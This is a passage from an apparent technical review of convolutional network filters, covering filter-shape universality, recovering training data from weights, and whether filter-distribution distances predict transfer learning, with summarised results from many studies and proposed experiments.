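Subtracting the shared starting weights would reduce this problem, but the method instead subtracts an average for each feature, which can leave much of the original weight pattern in place. The same concern applies to the study's 500 language-model adapters, which all modify the same model, Mistral-7B.

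The tests on convolutional networks are more relevant but smaller. Besides the ResNet-50s, Kaushik and colleagues analysed 20 StyleGAN2 image generators. They rebuilt each generator using directions from the other 19, and the images were of comparable quality. They also scored how suitable each collection was for this kind of analysis, and both the ResNet-50s and the generators scored low. They say that their theory doesn't prove universality and leave experiments that isolate individual factors to future work.

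### The same shapes in different proportions

Babaiee and colleagues conclude that depthwise layers tend towards the eight filters "regardless of task or architecture". HorNet gives some support to the claim about architecture. The evidence on task and data is weaker, because the greedy search kept whichever filters ConvNeXt V2 Tiny needed to classify ImageNet photographs. A network for X-rays might need a shape that the search discarded. *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, by Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues, argues that deep filters stay general across image domains, but filters can be useful in a new domain without resembling the ones a network would learn there.

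ConvNeXt V2 has a higher share of classified filters than ConvNeXt, but this comparison doesn't isolate the cause either. V2 adds a normalisation step that makes channels compete, and it was pretrained by masked autoencoding. The new design, the new objective or both could explain the difference.

Even if every network used the same eight shapes, networks could differ in how often they used each one. For example, if one network has 50% spots, 30% edges and 20% crosses, and another has 30%, 30% and 40%, the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence between their proportions is 0.24. A fingerprint of the training data could consist entirely of such differences.

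The proportions of these shapes vary by network and layer. In ConvNeXt V2, Babaiee and colleagues found that spots dominate the early layers and crosses become more common with depth, until they make up nearly all the recognised shapes in the last layer. EfficientNet-B4 has far fewer crosses. It also has a layer with many solid squares, a shape the researchers found only among 5×5 filters. When they retrained this network with two different seeds, the proportions in each layer followed a similar trend, so they may be useful as a fingerprint.

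It is much less clear whether the filters vary with the training images. The researchers report no significant difference between networks trained on the thousand-class ImageNet and those trained on the larger version, but the smaller collection is essentially part of the larger one. The 18 published versions of ConvNeXt V2 fall into two groups with different proportions of filter shapes, one of eleven versions and one of seven. The main difference is that one group has more crosses and fewer spots, and it disappears if spots and crosses are counted as the same shape. The training data can't fully explain the split, because eight versions were trained only on the smaller ImageNet and ten used the larger one.

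The starting weights can also affect the proportions. Babaiee and colleagues started a ConvMixer with a chosen mixture of spots, crosses and derivatives, and the mixture changed little over 50 passes through ImageNet. After training, 96% of its filters were classifiable, compared with 57% after an ordinary random start. This was a single run, but it suggests that a network's proportions may partly reflect how it was initialised.

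The strongest sign that the data affects the filters comes from training the same ConvMixer design on less varied images. With only ten ImageNet classes, or with CIFAR-10, the filters showed no clear patterns. The researchers suggest that the shapes appear only when a network learns to understand images in general instead of memorising examples. But they deliberately trained the ten-class network without regularisation so that it would memorise. And Trockman and colleagues found highly structured covariances in ConvMixers trained on CIFAR-10. Their standard network had eight layers of 256 filters, one-twelfth as many filters as the 32 layers of 768 in the network without clear patterns. The patterns may therefore be missing because the network was oversized, not because of the images. Gavrikov and Keuper's survey similarly found many degenerate layers in oversized networks.

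To separate these effects, one could train a single ConvNeXt design from scratch on equally large sets of photographs, scans and fractals, with several seeds for each, and count how many filters have each shape. If the filters were independent, sampling noise in a network with 6,624 of them would typically move a share of 50% by only about 0.6 percentage points. The variation between seeds would probably be larger, and it would determine whether the proportions of shapes in one network are enough to tell what it was trained on.

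## Can a network's training data be identified from its weights?

A network's training data can often be identified from its weights if there are only a few candidate datasets or if the networks being compared all started from the same weights. In the latest tests on fine-tuned networks, a program could tell whether a given class was in the training data up to 97% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. But no published experiment appears to show that such programs recognise a kind of image, such as X-rays, rather than other features of a dataset.

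### How weak clues add up

A small D between two groups doesn't rule out identification, because each network has many filters. Suppose that 51% of the filters in X-ray networks are spots, compared with 49% in photograph networks. The symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence J between the two is only 0.0016. With n independent filters from one network, the best guess about its training images is right with a probability of about

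Φ(√(nJ) / 2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies to the left of z, measured in standard deviations from the centre.

| Independent filters | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| 1 | 51% |
| 100 | 58% |
| 1,000 | 74% |
| 10,000 | 98% |

Filters in one network aren't independent, though. They share a training run, with the same random seed, weight decay and number of passes through the data, so the proportion of spots will vary from one X-ray network to the next. If it typically varies by three percentage points, 10,000 filters give the right answer only 63% of the time, and a million filters do no better. In statistical terms, the effective number of filters is

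n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between two filters in the same network. Here ρ is only 0.0036, but it reduces 10,000 filters to the equivalent of about 270.

Adding more filters of the same kind soon stops helping, but a classifier that takes weights as input can still benefit from their scale, their layer, how coefficients combine and the connections between channels. D leaves out all of these, at least when it pools a network's layers.

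### The first experiments

Eilertsen and colleagues trained each network on one of five datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), clothes (Fashion-MNIST) or object photographs (CIFAR-10 and STL-10). Every dataset had ten classes, and the researchers resized all the images to 32 pixels, so neither the number of classes nor the image size could be used to identify the dataset. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

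In one test, Eilertsen and colleagues used networks that all had the same architecture. After discarding those that had failed to learn, they had 1,758 networks for training their classifiers and 880 for testing them. A deep classifier that used all 92,868 weights identified each network's training dataset with fairly high accuracy. A much simpler linear classifier was almost as accurate with the 480 summary statistics mentioned earlier, which include the mean and variance of each type of weight in each layer. It did worse when the researchers computed the statistics over the whole network, which suggests that layer position matters.

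The most useful statistics were the extremes of the differences between neighbouring first-layer weights, which reflect how strongly that layer's filters respond to edges. Judging by the weight counts, the first layer has only 24 of the network's 664 filters.

Another test used networks with different architectures and gave the classifier 5,000 consecutive weights, about 5% of a typical network. The classifier still did better than guessing, and it did best with weights from convolutional layers. The dataset was generally harder to identify than the training algorithm, the activation function (the nonlinear step after each layer) or the method of setting the starting weights.

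In *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020) trained about 120,000 networks, each with 4,970 weights, on four datasets. They used the weights to predict each network's accuracy, not which dataset it was trained on. For greyscale CIFAR-10, 56 summary statistics of the weights explained 98.4% of the variation in accuracy, slightly more than the raw weights did (97.0%). A predictor trained on networks from one dataset could also rank networks from another by accuracy, with rank correlations between 0.60 and 0.80.

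Most of the MNIST networks were more than 60% accurate, while the best greyscale CIFAR-10 network reached only 56%. A classifier trained to identify a network's dataset from its weights might therefore recognise MNIST networks partly by signs of successful training, not by anything specific to digits.

Accuracy also depends on the number of candidates. In *MLDS*, Clemens (2021) trained recurrent networks, which process sequences, to imitate simulated machines. With five machines to choose from, the best classifiers identified the right one 100% of the time. With 100 machines, which were also more complex, the best classifiers were right 46% of the time, compared with the 1% expected from guessing.

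### Networks with a shared starting point

This research is now called weight-space learning. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) divides it into understanding weights, summarising them and generating new ones. One practical aim is to identify a published network's training data when its documentation is missing, as it often is on Hugging Face. Most such networks are fine-tuned versions of a few pretrained ones, which makes the task much easier.

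Horwitz, Cavia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts*, tested whether a linear classifier could identify from a network's weights which classes it had been trained on. They trained two groups of 500 ResNet-9s, each network on 25 classes drawn at random from the same 50 classes of CIFAR-100. In one group, every network started from different random weights. In the other, they all started from a single network that had been trained for one epoch on 25 other classes. The classifier was right 84.4% of the time for the group with a shared start and 50.2% for the other, where guessing gives 50%.

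One likely reason is that channels are numbered arbitrarily, and a layer with 64 channels has about 10⁸⁹ possible orders. A linear classifier compares weights position by position, so it needs the channels to be aligned, and a shared start keeps them roughly aligned. Networks with random starts may therefore still contain traces of their classes despite the 50.2% result, and a classifier that ignores channel order might find them. *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks* (2021) describes a classifier of this kind, which earlier researchers had used to infer properties of training data.

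Horwitz and colleagues also built Model Jungle, a collection that includes 4,000 classifiers fine-tuned from four pretrained networks: a ResNet-101 and three vision transformers. Each classifier was trained on a random 50 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, and the task is to predict, for each class, whether it was one of the 50. Their method, ProbeX, multiplies the weights of one layer by learned vectors and passes the results to a small neural network. It was right 84.2% of the time for the ResNets.

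*What Linear Probes Miss* (Heo, Seo and Yoo, 2026) raised this to 92.2%. Its method also uses WWᵀ and WᵀW, where W is a layer's weights written as a table with one row per output channel. WWᵀ records how similar the rows are to each other, and WᵀW does the same for the columns. These similarities are joint patterns of the kind that D leaves out, but they added only a little, since the method reached 91.2% on the ResNets without them.

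Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) report the best results so far in *The Reference Matters*. They subtract the pretrained weights before trying to identify the training data. Suppose a weight was 0.500 before fine-tuning, and is 0.502 in one network and 0.498 in another. The two values differ by less than 1%, but the changes, +0.002 and −0.002, have opposite signs. The table compares the accuracy achieved with different inputs, where guessing gives 50%.

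| Input to the classifier | ResNet-101 | Supervised transformer | Masked-autoencoder transformer | DINO transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary statistics | 65.8% | 52.4% | 50.5% | 50.5% |
| Raw weights | 91.1% | 92.4% | 81.2% | 77.9% |
| Weights minus random numbers | 91.2% | 92.3% | 82.5% | 76.8% |
| Weights minus pretrained weights | 96.8% | 95.9% | 83.8% | 77.9% |
| Weights minus a learned reference | 97.3% | 96.5% | 85.2% | 79.1% |

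Subtracting random numbers of the same overall size made little difference, so the gain comes from removing what the networks have in common. The method works even without the pretrained weights, because the learned reference starts as the average of the fine-tuned networks.

Summary statistics predicted the three transformers' training classes little better than guessing, although methods using the same networks' full weights identified many of them. Two collections of networks can therefore have almost identical overall distributions while individual networks remain identifiable. However, the full-weight methods also use the weights that mix channels, so their success doesn't show that filter shapes reveal the training classes.

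Even 97.3% accuracy falls well short of complete identification. The program gives about 97 correct answers out of 100 for each network, and if its errors were independent, it would get all 100 right for only about 7% of networks.

Training data is easier to identify when it all comes from a single class. Horwitz and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the image generator Stable Diffusion on 5 to 10 pictures each, all from one ImageNet class. Shin and colleagues picked the right class out of a thousand for 99.0% of these networks, and for 98.5% when the classes had been left out of their method's training. But these are LoRA weights, which store the changes from fine-tuning separately, and the result may not carry over to convolutional filters.

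### Images or side effects?

Eilertsen and colleagues' datasets differed in size as well as subject matter. STL-10 has 5,000 labelled training images, while the others have between 45,000 and about 73,000. The amount of training data can itself strongly affect the weights. *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* (2024) reports that the overall magnitude of LoRA weights is a good predictor of the number of training images, and estimates that number with a mean absolute error of 0.36 images.

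Colour could also reveal the training dataset. MNIST and Fashion-MNIST are greyscale, so Eilertsen and colleagues copied each image into all three colour channels. Unless random alterations to the images make the channels differ, the three filters that connect them to one output channel receive identical updates, so any differences between these filters stay as they were at the start of training. A classifier could use this to separate the greyscale datasets from the colour ones without detecting digits or clothes.

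The number of classes can also reveal a network's training dataset, because it determines the size of the last layer. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) prompts a language model to identify an image classifier's dataset from its printed weights, but the prompt also includes the image size and the number of classes. CIFAR-10 would be a sensible guess for 32-pixel colour images and ten classes, even without the weights.

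*Mixed Signals* (2026) checked for such guesses by using control networks that had never learned any task. It asked language models what networks for brain and heart recordings had learned to do. The best model scored 0.33, but it also scored 0.29 on the controls. Another model usually recognised the dataset from the electrode layout and sampling rate, then named the task that dataset is best known for.

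Model Jungle rules out most of these side effects. Every classifier in it was trained on 50 classes from the same collection of small photographs, with randomly varied training settings. Neither the number of classes nor the image format can explain how a program detects that one network was trained to recognize foxes and another wasn't. This is good evidence that weights can carry information about the content of the training data. However, each network was trained to tell its classes apart, so the information may come from the labels as much as from the images. All the images are also photographs, so Model Jungle provides no evidence on whether X-rays or sketches leave distinctive traces in the weights.

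### Which layers carry the information?

Eilertsen and colleagues found the first layer the most useful. Heo and colleagues found early layers of little use in ResNet-101, where average accuracy was 56% for early layers, 79% for middle ones and 84% for late ones. In the transformers, the middle layers gave the best results.

These findings are compatible because the tasks differ. Digits, clothes and photographs differ in their edges and textures, which the first layer detects. The classes of CIFAR-100 have much the same edges and textures, so a network has to combine them into larger patterns to tell a fox from a wolf. Fine-tuning may also leave early layers nearly unchanged, so they would contain little information about the fine-tuning data. If this explanation is right, a difference between X-rays and photographs should show up in early layers, and a difference between two sets of X-rays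 with different diagnoses in later ones.

A third study found no such concentration. In *WeightCLIP*, Asefaw, Tzevelekakis and colleagues (2026) trained one program to summarise networks and another to summarise datasets, using a contrastive objective to make each network's summary resemble that of its dataset. They divided each network into pieces and report that information about the dataset was spread evenly over them. But the program that summarises networks processes many pieces together, so it may have spread the information itself.

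### New architectures and new starting points

Eilertsen and colleagues' second test shows that a classifier can work on a mixture of architectures. But the test networks had the same range of architectures as the classifier's training networks, with 6 to 10 layers and filters 3, 5 or 7 pixels wide. Unterthiner and colleagues went further by applying a predictor trained on their tiny networks to much larger ResNets. Its rankings had correlations of 0.28 to 0.59 with the ResNets' test accuracy, but it did not predict their training data.

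Methods that depend on networks sharing a starting point transfer badly. When Horwitz and colleagues added networks with a second starting point to their classifier's training set, its accuracy on the original group fell from 84.4% to 75.2%, even though the training set was twice as large. With three starting points, accuracy was 68.6%. ProbeX can't handle networks fine-tuned from an unfamiliar pretrained network, so it needs a new classifier for each pretrained network. Shin and colleagues shared most of the classifier between their four pretrained networks, which lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points, but each network still needed its own reference and learned vectors.

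The pretrained network that a model was fine-tuned from is very easy to identify. Shin and colleagues pooled 2,988 fine-tuned transformers with the same architecture, and a standard clustering program sorted them perfectly by pretrained network. The three pretrained networks had different objectives, but the result doesn't show that the objective can be identified from the weights. With only one pretrained network per objective, the program may simply have grouped models that began fine-tuning from the same weights. Models fine-tuned from two DINO networks with different random seeds might well have ended up in separate clusters.

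The need for a shared start is less of a problem in practice because many public models have one. Horwitz and colleagues examined about 250,000 Hugging Face models of known origin and found that over 70% belonged to 196 groups, each with at least 100 models descended from a common ancestor. For a network trained from scratch, or one with an unknown ancestor, none of these methods offers a tested way to recover the training data.

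### An experiment that would settle it

To test whether the kind of image a network was trained on leaves a trace in its weights, one could train ResNet-18s from scratch on photographs, X-rays, satellite images and fractals. Each kind should include five separate datasets, because a classifier that learned from only one X-ray dataset might recognise the scanner or the hospital instead. Training 200 networks per dataset would give 4,000 in total, or 1,000 per kind of image. *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks* used a similar number, 800 per data source.

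Every dataset would need the same number of greyscale images, at the same resolution and split evenly among the same number of classes. Training should also use the same weight decay, image alterations and number of passes through the data. Accuracy is harder to equalise, but one could choose easier or harder classes until the networks trained on each kind of image performed about equally well. Half the networks could start from one shared set of random weights and the rest from different sets, to measure how much a shared start helps identification.

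The classifier should learn from networks trained on four datasets of each kind and be tested on networks trained on the fifth, with a different dataset held out in each of five rounds. This gives a sample size of 20, the number of held-out datasets, regardless of how many networks are trained on each. Random guessing among the four kinds would get ten or more of the 20 right only about 1.4% of the time. Untrained networks would serve as a control, since the classifier should do no better than chance on them.

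Finally, one could repeat the test with different inputs, starting with the coefficient distributions that D compares and then adding layer position, filter strength and the connections between channels. If the classifier succeeded with the distributions alone, the shapes of the filters would be enough to identify the kind of image the network was trained on. If it succeeded only with the connections, surveys of filter shapes would lack the information needed to identify the training data.

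## Do filter comparisons predict what will transfer?

No published study appears to have tested whether the filter shift D between two networks predicts how well one network's filters will work in the other. Existing transfer experiments suggest that D would be a poor guide, because it has the same value in both directions, while the effect of copying filters can depend on the direction. In one experiment, filters from a network trained on food photographs raised accuracy on pet photographs by 9.5 percentage points, while filters copied the other way lowered accuracy on food photographs by 9.1 points.

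### The missing correlation

In *CNN Filter DB*, Gavrikov and Keuper describe D as a "transfer distance" and call the filters of GAN discriminators the "least transferable". They conclude that any large, varied dataset will do for pretraining, but they base this on filter comparisons, not transfer experiments.

To supply the missing evidence, one could rank several source networks by D and by their accuracy after transfer to one target task, and check whether the rankings agree. A common measure of agreement is Kendall's tau:

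τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Four source networks make six pairs, so if the rankings agree on five pairs and disagree on one, τ is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

Kazemi, Rezvani and Baktashmotlagh (2025), in *Benchmarking Transferability*, came closest to such a test. They used each source network's predictions as labels for the target images, trained the network on those labels for two passes, and measured the Wasserstein distance between its weights before and after. They took a smaller distance as a sign of better transfer. For supervised networks pretrained on CIFAR-100 or on Caltech101, a small photo collection, this distance ranked the sources better than established scores based on the networks' outputs. One of those scores, ETran, had an average correlation with the true ranking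 of 0.562 for networks pretrained on ImageNet, but 0.143 for networks pretrained on CIFAR-100.

This method compares a network before and after training on the target images. D compares two finished networks and uses no images, so the success of one measure is little evidence that the other works.

### The belief that late layers specialise

Yosinski and colleagues measured transfer directly, eight years before the survey. They randomly split the thousand ImageNet classes into halves, A and B, with about 645,000 images each, and trained an eight-layer network similar to AlexNet on each half. They then copied the first few layers of network A into a new network, froze them, and trained the remaining layers on B. As a baseline, they did the same with layers from network B. This self-transfer shows how much accuracy a network loses from freezing alone.

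In self-transfer, new networks with one or two frozen layers matched the original's accuracy of 62.5%. Networks with three to six frozen layers did worse, especially those with four or five, even though the original's later layers had worked well with the same frozen layers. Neighbouring layers had adapted to each other while training together, and training the later layers alone couldn't restore that match. Yosinski and colleagues call this fragile co-adaptation.

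Layers from network A transferred almost perfectly up to the second layer, and then accuracy fell. The loss of co-adaptation between layers explains most of the fall at layers three to five. At layers six and seven, most of the fall came from the layers being specific to A. Those two layers are fully connected in AlexNet, so they have no small filters that slide over an image. The clearest specialisation therefore appeared in layers that a survey of filters would not include.

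The researchers also tried a harder split, with 551 classes of man-made objects in one half and 449 natural classes in the other. When they froze seven layers, accuracy dropped by 25 points, compared with 8 for the random halves. So transfer gets worse as tasks become less alike, but the researchers judged likeness by subject matter, not by comparing filters.

When the copied layers were allowed to keep learning, the losses disappeared. Networks that started with layers from the other half did better than networks trained only on the target half by 1.6 points on average. Self-transfer with the same amount of extra training produced no such gain, so longer training doesn't explain the improvement.

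### From man-made objects to natural ones

*The Master Key Filters Hypothesis* repeats the experiment on the harder split, between man-made and natural classes, with ConvNeXt-Tiny. Babaiee and colleagues copied only the depthwise filters from the network trained on man-made classes, froze them, and trained everything else on the natural classes. Accuracy was 86.9%, the same as with filters trained on the natural classes. It was 86.2% when they shuffled the copied filters across layers, and 86.9% when they used only the filters from the first three layers and repeated them throughout the network.

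The repeated filters count against D as a predictor of transfer. In the related ConvNeXt V2 networks, spots dominate the early layers and crosses dominate the late layers, so filling a whole network with early filters probably changes its filter distribution a great deal without reducing accuracy.

However, Yosinski and colleagues froze whole layers in the 2014 experiment, including the weights that mix channels, while Babaiee and colleagues let those weights adapt, so the results are not directly comparable. Babaiee and colleagues' test with ResNet-50 is closer to the 2014 experiment because they froze all 49 convolutional layers. The network kept 92.5% of its accuracy. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 kept much less, nearly as little as the 2014 network.

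Babaiee and colleagues take this as evidence against specialisation, because if late layers did specialise, those in deeper and more accurate networks should be the most specialised. But with every convolutional layer frozen, only the final classifier can learn, and it receives 2,048 numbers per image in ResNet-50, compared with 512 in the two smaller networks. The result may simply reflect the larger number of features available to ResNet-50's classifier.

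They also reversed the experiment in ResNet-18, freezing the late layers and retraining the early ones. They point out that the 2014 reasoning, applied to these results, would make the late layers general and the early ones specialised. Accuracy seems to fall as more of a network is frozen, whichever end the freezing starts from, so a falling curve alone is weak evidence of specialisation.

### Seven datasets, including sketches

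Babaiee and colleagues then trained ConvNeXt Femto, a small network, on six datasets. They copied all the depthwise filters from each trained network into a new one, froze them, and trained the rest of the new network on each of the six datasets in turn. They also used filters from a network trained on ImageNet. The columns from ImageNet onwards are labelled by the source of the filters and give the difference from self-transfer in percentage points.

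| Target (training images) | Ordinary training | Self-transfer | ImageNet | Food | Sketch | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | Pets | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food (75,000) | 87.6% | 87.3% | +0.3 | – | −1.2 | −3.7 | −5.5 | −9.1 | −8.2 |
| Sketch (50,000) | 66.6% | 66.6% | +0.5 | 0.0 | – | −1.4 | −2.5 | −5.0 | −5.6 |
| CIFAR-10 (50,000) | 96.9% | 97.1% | 0.0 | −0.1 | +0.1 | – | −0.7 | −1.1 | −1.3 |
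| STL-10 (5,000) | 80.4% | 82.7% | +0.5 | +1.2 | +1.9 | +2.5 | – | −3.4 | −3.4 |
| Pets (3,680) | 36.3% | 52.4% | +3.6 | +9.5 | +11.5 | +4.4 | +7.6 | – | −7.2 |
| Flowers (2,040) | 66.0% | 69.1% | +4.1 | +2.5 | +2.3 | +4.2 | +2.7 | −0.1 | – |

The self-transfer baseline matters most for Pets. Freezing the network's own filters and retraining the rest raised accuracy from 36.3% to 52.4%, a gain of 16.1 points without any food photographs. The food filters raised accuracy by 25.6 points over ordinary training, but only 9.5 points over self-transfer.

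The sketch network learned from hand-drawn pictures of 345 kinds of object, a kind of image missing from Gavrikov and Keuper's survey. Its filters were the best for Pets and lost only 1.2 points on Food. Drawings contain little fur or colour, so a resemblance between the images can hardly explain the gain. The study did not measure the shift between sketch and photograph filters, so the result doesn't show that the two kinds of image produce the same filters.

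A symmetric measure such as D cannot account for effects in this table that depend on the direction of transfer. D has a single value for Food and Pets, but the effects are +9.5 in one direction and −9.1 in the other. The best single prediction for both is +0.2, which is wrong by 9.3 points each way. The unsymmetrized Kullback–Leibler divergence would give a value for each direction, but the smaller value would not necessarily belong to the better transfer.

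Using D to predict transfer also assumes that the target network's own filters are ideal, since their distance from themselves is zero. But on both Pets and Flowers, five of the six other sources did better than the target's own filters. A source could have a large D from the pet network because its filters are better.

### Dataset size and training time

Dataset size explains much of the pattern. The six smaller datasets form 15 pairs, and in 14 of them one dataset is clearly larger than the other. In all 14, transfer from the larger dataset to the smaller one worked better than the reverse.

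Size is less useful for choosing among sources. Ranking the six other sources by size gives a τ of 0.80 for Food, 0.40 for Flowers and only 0.13 for Pets. ImageNet's filters helped Pets less than those from sketches, food or CIFAR-10. Neither size nor subject matter predicts this, because ImageNet is by far the largest source and has 118 classes of dogs by Yosinski and colleagues' count.

The apparent effect of dataset size may also be due to training time. The later study of the eight filters, which reports the same ordinary accuracies for Femto, lists 300 passes through the data in batches of 4,096 images. At that batch size, the pet network would have updated its weights only about 300 times, compared with about 5,500 for the food network. The pet network's filters may be poor because it trained too briefly, rather than because pet photographs contain too little for a network to learn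 from. Training on 3,680 food photographs, and training on Pets for longer, would separate these explanations.

The source network also matters. When Babaiee and colleagues took ImageNet filters from larger ConvNeXt networks instead of Femto, accuracy on Pets rose by another 10.5 to 11 points. Filters from three HorNet networks, which have a different design, added 2.8 to 7.3 points. Changing the source network while keeping the dataset fixed therefore made as much difference as most changes of dataset.

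These networks would allow a direct test of D. One could compute D between each source and the target network, rank the sources for each target by D, and check whether the resulting τ exceeds the τ values for size. ConvNeXt has 7×7 filters, so the calculation would need 49 components instead of nine.

### Is there really no mutual harm?

Babaiee and colleagues write that they never saw two datasets harm each other. Such mutual harm is what one would expect if filters were specific to their training data. Read literally, the table contradicts their claim. Pets and Flowers lost accuracy in both directions (−0.1 and −7.2), as did Food and CIFAR-10 (−0.1 and −3.7). Food and Sketch are borderline, with changes printed as −0.0 and −1.2.

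The smaller losses are negligible, since 0.1 points on Flowers is about six test images. No pair lost heavily in both directions, but the table is a weak test of mutual harm. Most pairs combine a large dataset with a small one, and the benefit of better-trained filters can easily hide the harm from a poor match. Food, Sketch and CIFAR-10 are closer in size, and among these three, using filters from another dataset lowered accuracy by about one point on average. No repeated runs are reported, so this drop could be a small effect of the images or it could be chance.

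### Frozen pointwise layers

Pointwise layers gave very different results. When Babaiee and colleagues froze a network's own pointwise layers and retrained the rest on the same dataset, accuracy fell below that of ordinary training, from 87.6% to 63.6% on Food, from 66.6% to 47.7% on Sketch and from 96.9% to 87.7% on CIFAR-10. They describe the drop as consistent, but on Pets accuracy rose from 36.3% to 43.6%.

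These layers came from the same dataset, so the loss can't be explained by pointwise layers being specific to their dataset and depthwise filters being general. The original network had suitable depthwise filters, but training failed to find them again and produced noisier ones instead. Babaiee and colleagues suggest fragile co-adaptation as the cause, as in the 2014 experiment.

Frozen transfer therefore doesn't show how general the pointwise layers are. This is a large gap in the evidence, because those layers hold most of a network's weights, and Guth and Ménard found that labels affect channel mixing far more than they affect filter shapes. If the source dataset affects transfer mainly through channel mixing, D would not detect the effect.

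### Eight filters and random filters

If transfer depended on filters suited to the target images, a few generic filters should do worse than filters learned from a million photographs. Babaiee and colleagues tested this in *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters* by training networks on small datasets with their eight filter shapes frozen.

| Dataset and network | Ordinary training | Frozen ImageNet filters | Eight frozen shapes |
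|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, Atto | 38.4% | 58.5% | 66.5% |
| Pets, Femto | 36.3% | 56.0% | 66.4% |
| Pets, Pico | 40.1% | 66.3% | 72.8% |
| Pets, Tiny | 65.4% | 80.1% | 81.8% |
| Flowers, Femto | 66.0% | 73.2% | 77.7% |
| Flowers, Tiny | 75.7% | 81.8% | 85.1% |
| STL-10, Femto | 80.4% | 83.2% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-10, Femto | 96.9% | 97.1% | 96.3% |

On Pets and Flowers, the eight shapes beat the ImageNet filters in every size of network. Filter shape can limit accuracy when there are few training images, since a network has trouble learning good 7×7 filters from 3,680 photographs. But the filters don't seem to need to be specific to pets. The eight shapes also came from a network trained on ImageNet, so they probably beat the Femto filters because they are cleaner. When Babaiee and colleagues put ImageNet filters from ConvNeXt Tiny in Femto, accuracy was roughly 67%, about the same as with the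 eight shapes.

On CIFAR-10, with 50,000 images, the eight ready-made filter shapes no longer had an advantage and performed slightly worse than filters trained in the ordinary way.

Random filters are a more extreme control. As described earlier, many networks with pointwise layers after their spatial ones lose little accuracy when the spatial filters stay random. In *The Power of Linear Combinations*, Gavrikov and Keuper also added a pointwise layer after every spatial layer of a ResNet-20, with nothing in between, and varied how many random filters each pointwise layer could mix. With 128 times the usual number, the network reached 91.89% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 61.31% on CIFAR-100, averaged over at least four runs, compared with 91.60% and 60.84% for an ordinary ResNet-20. On ImageNet, a similar network with random filters did not outperform the ordinary one.

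The filters that this network effectively applies aren't random, because each is a learned mixture of random ones. But the stored filters would still look like noise, and their D from the filters of an ordinary network of the same accuracy would be large. The stored shapes matter little if the network can mix enough of them to produce the filters the task requires. They matter more in networks that can't do this, which may be why accuracy fell to near chance in Yosinski and colleagues' networks with three or more random layers. They matter more for large filters too. Gavrikov and Keuper found that learning the filters helps more as filter size increases, because independent random weights rarely form a smooth 7×7 pattern.

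### Transferring the distribution instead of the weights

Several researchers have transferred a distribution of filters without the connections between them. These experiments are the closest counterpart to D because they show what a network gains from the distribution alone.

Aygün, Aytar and Ekenel (2017), in *Exploiting Convolution Filter Patterns for Transfer Learning*, fitted a mixture of 1,000 bell curves to the 3×3 filters of a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet. While training another network, they added a penalty to the objective:

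λ × Σᵢ −log P(wᵢ)

Here P(wᵢ) is the mixture's probability density at filter wᵢ, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. An unusual filter has a low density and a large penalty, so training moves it towards the nearest common pattern.

They pretrained a network briefly on photographs of places and then fine-tuned it to recognise scenes in sketches. After 25,000 steps of pretraining, the penalty raised accuracy from 33.05% to 40.75%, counting an answer as correct if it was among the network's top five guesses. After 50,000 steps, it raised accuracy less, from 37.65% to 41.1%. A network fully pretrained on ImageNet reached 53.6%. The differences were much smaller on clip art, where accuracy after 50,000 steps was 63.0% without the penalty and 64.5% with it, compared with 64.8% for full pretraining.

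Common filter shapes seem to provide some of the benefit of pretraining, but well under half of it on sketches. Aygün and colleagues did not compare their penalty with an equally strong one based on other shapes, so part of the gain may come from constraining the filters, regardless of which shapes are used.

In *The Deep Weight Prior*, Atanov, Ashukha and colleagues (2018) trained a separate program for each layer to generate new filters resembling those of trained networks. They used these programs as a prior, an assumption made before training about which weights are plausible. With 50 to 1,000 training images of handwritten digits, this prior gave better average accuracy than two standard priors that ignore spatial patterns. In another test, which froze the filters and trained only the rest of the network, generated filters did far better than random ones and nearly as well as filters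 from trained networks. But the source and target datasets were very similar, such as CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10, so the study doesn't show whether filters learned from less similar images would do worse.

Kuzina, Egorov and Burnaev applied the same method to brain scans in *Bayesian Generative Models for Knowledge Transfer in MRI Semantic Segmentation Problems* (2019). They learned the prior from patients with multiple sclerosis and used it to outline tumours. The table gives the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and true tumour, divided by their combined size. A perfect match scores 1.

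| Tumour scans for training | Filter prior | Copied weights, fine-tuned | Copied weights, middle layers frozen | Random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| 20 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

With up to 20 training scans, using the distribution of filters as a prior worked better than copying the weights, which did slightly worse than starting from scratch. With 100 scans, the prior no longer had an advantage. The results with fewer scans fit the idea that filter shapes carry over between diseases but their connections do not. However, the prior came from 20 networks and the copied weights from one, and only the networks with the prior used Bayesian training, which can itself prevent overfitting.

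### What carries the benefit?

In *Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks*, Yu and Guth (2026) tried to find which part of the weights makes pretraining useful. They gave CIFAR-10 images random labels and measured how long a network with six convolutional layers took to memorise them. After a short warm-up, each pass of pretraining on other random labels saved about one pass of later training. For a few passes, pretraining on pure-noise images saved more training time than it took.

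Yu and Guth then kept only some of the pretrained weights and reset the rest. The final layer's contribution came entirely from the scale of its weights, which had grown about 24-fold, and it disappeared when they scaled the weights back. The convolutional weights still helped at their original scale. Part of their benefit came from their covariance, meaning how the weights in a layer vary together. To preserve that benefit, they had to realign the channels between layers, so it did not depend on filter shape alone.

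Noise has no edges or textures, so a source dataset can speed up later training without resembling the target images in any obvious way. But the experiment used one small network memorising meaningless labels, and faster memorisation doesn't imply higher accuracy on new images.

### Freezing layers and choosing a source network

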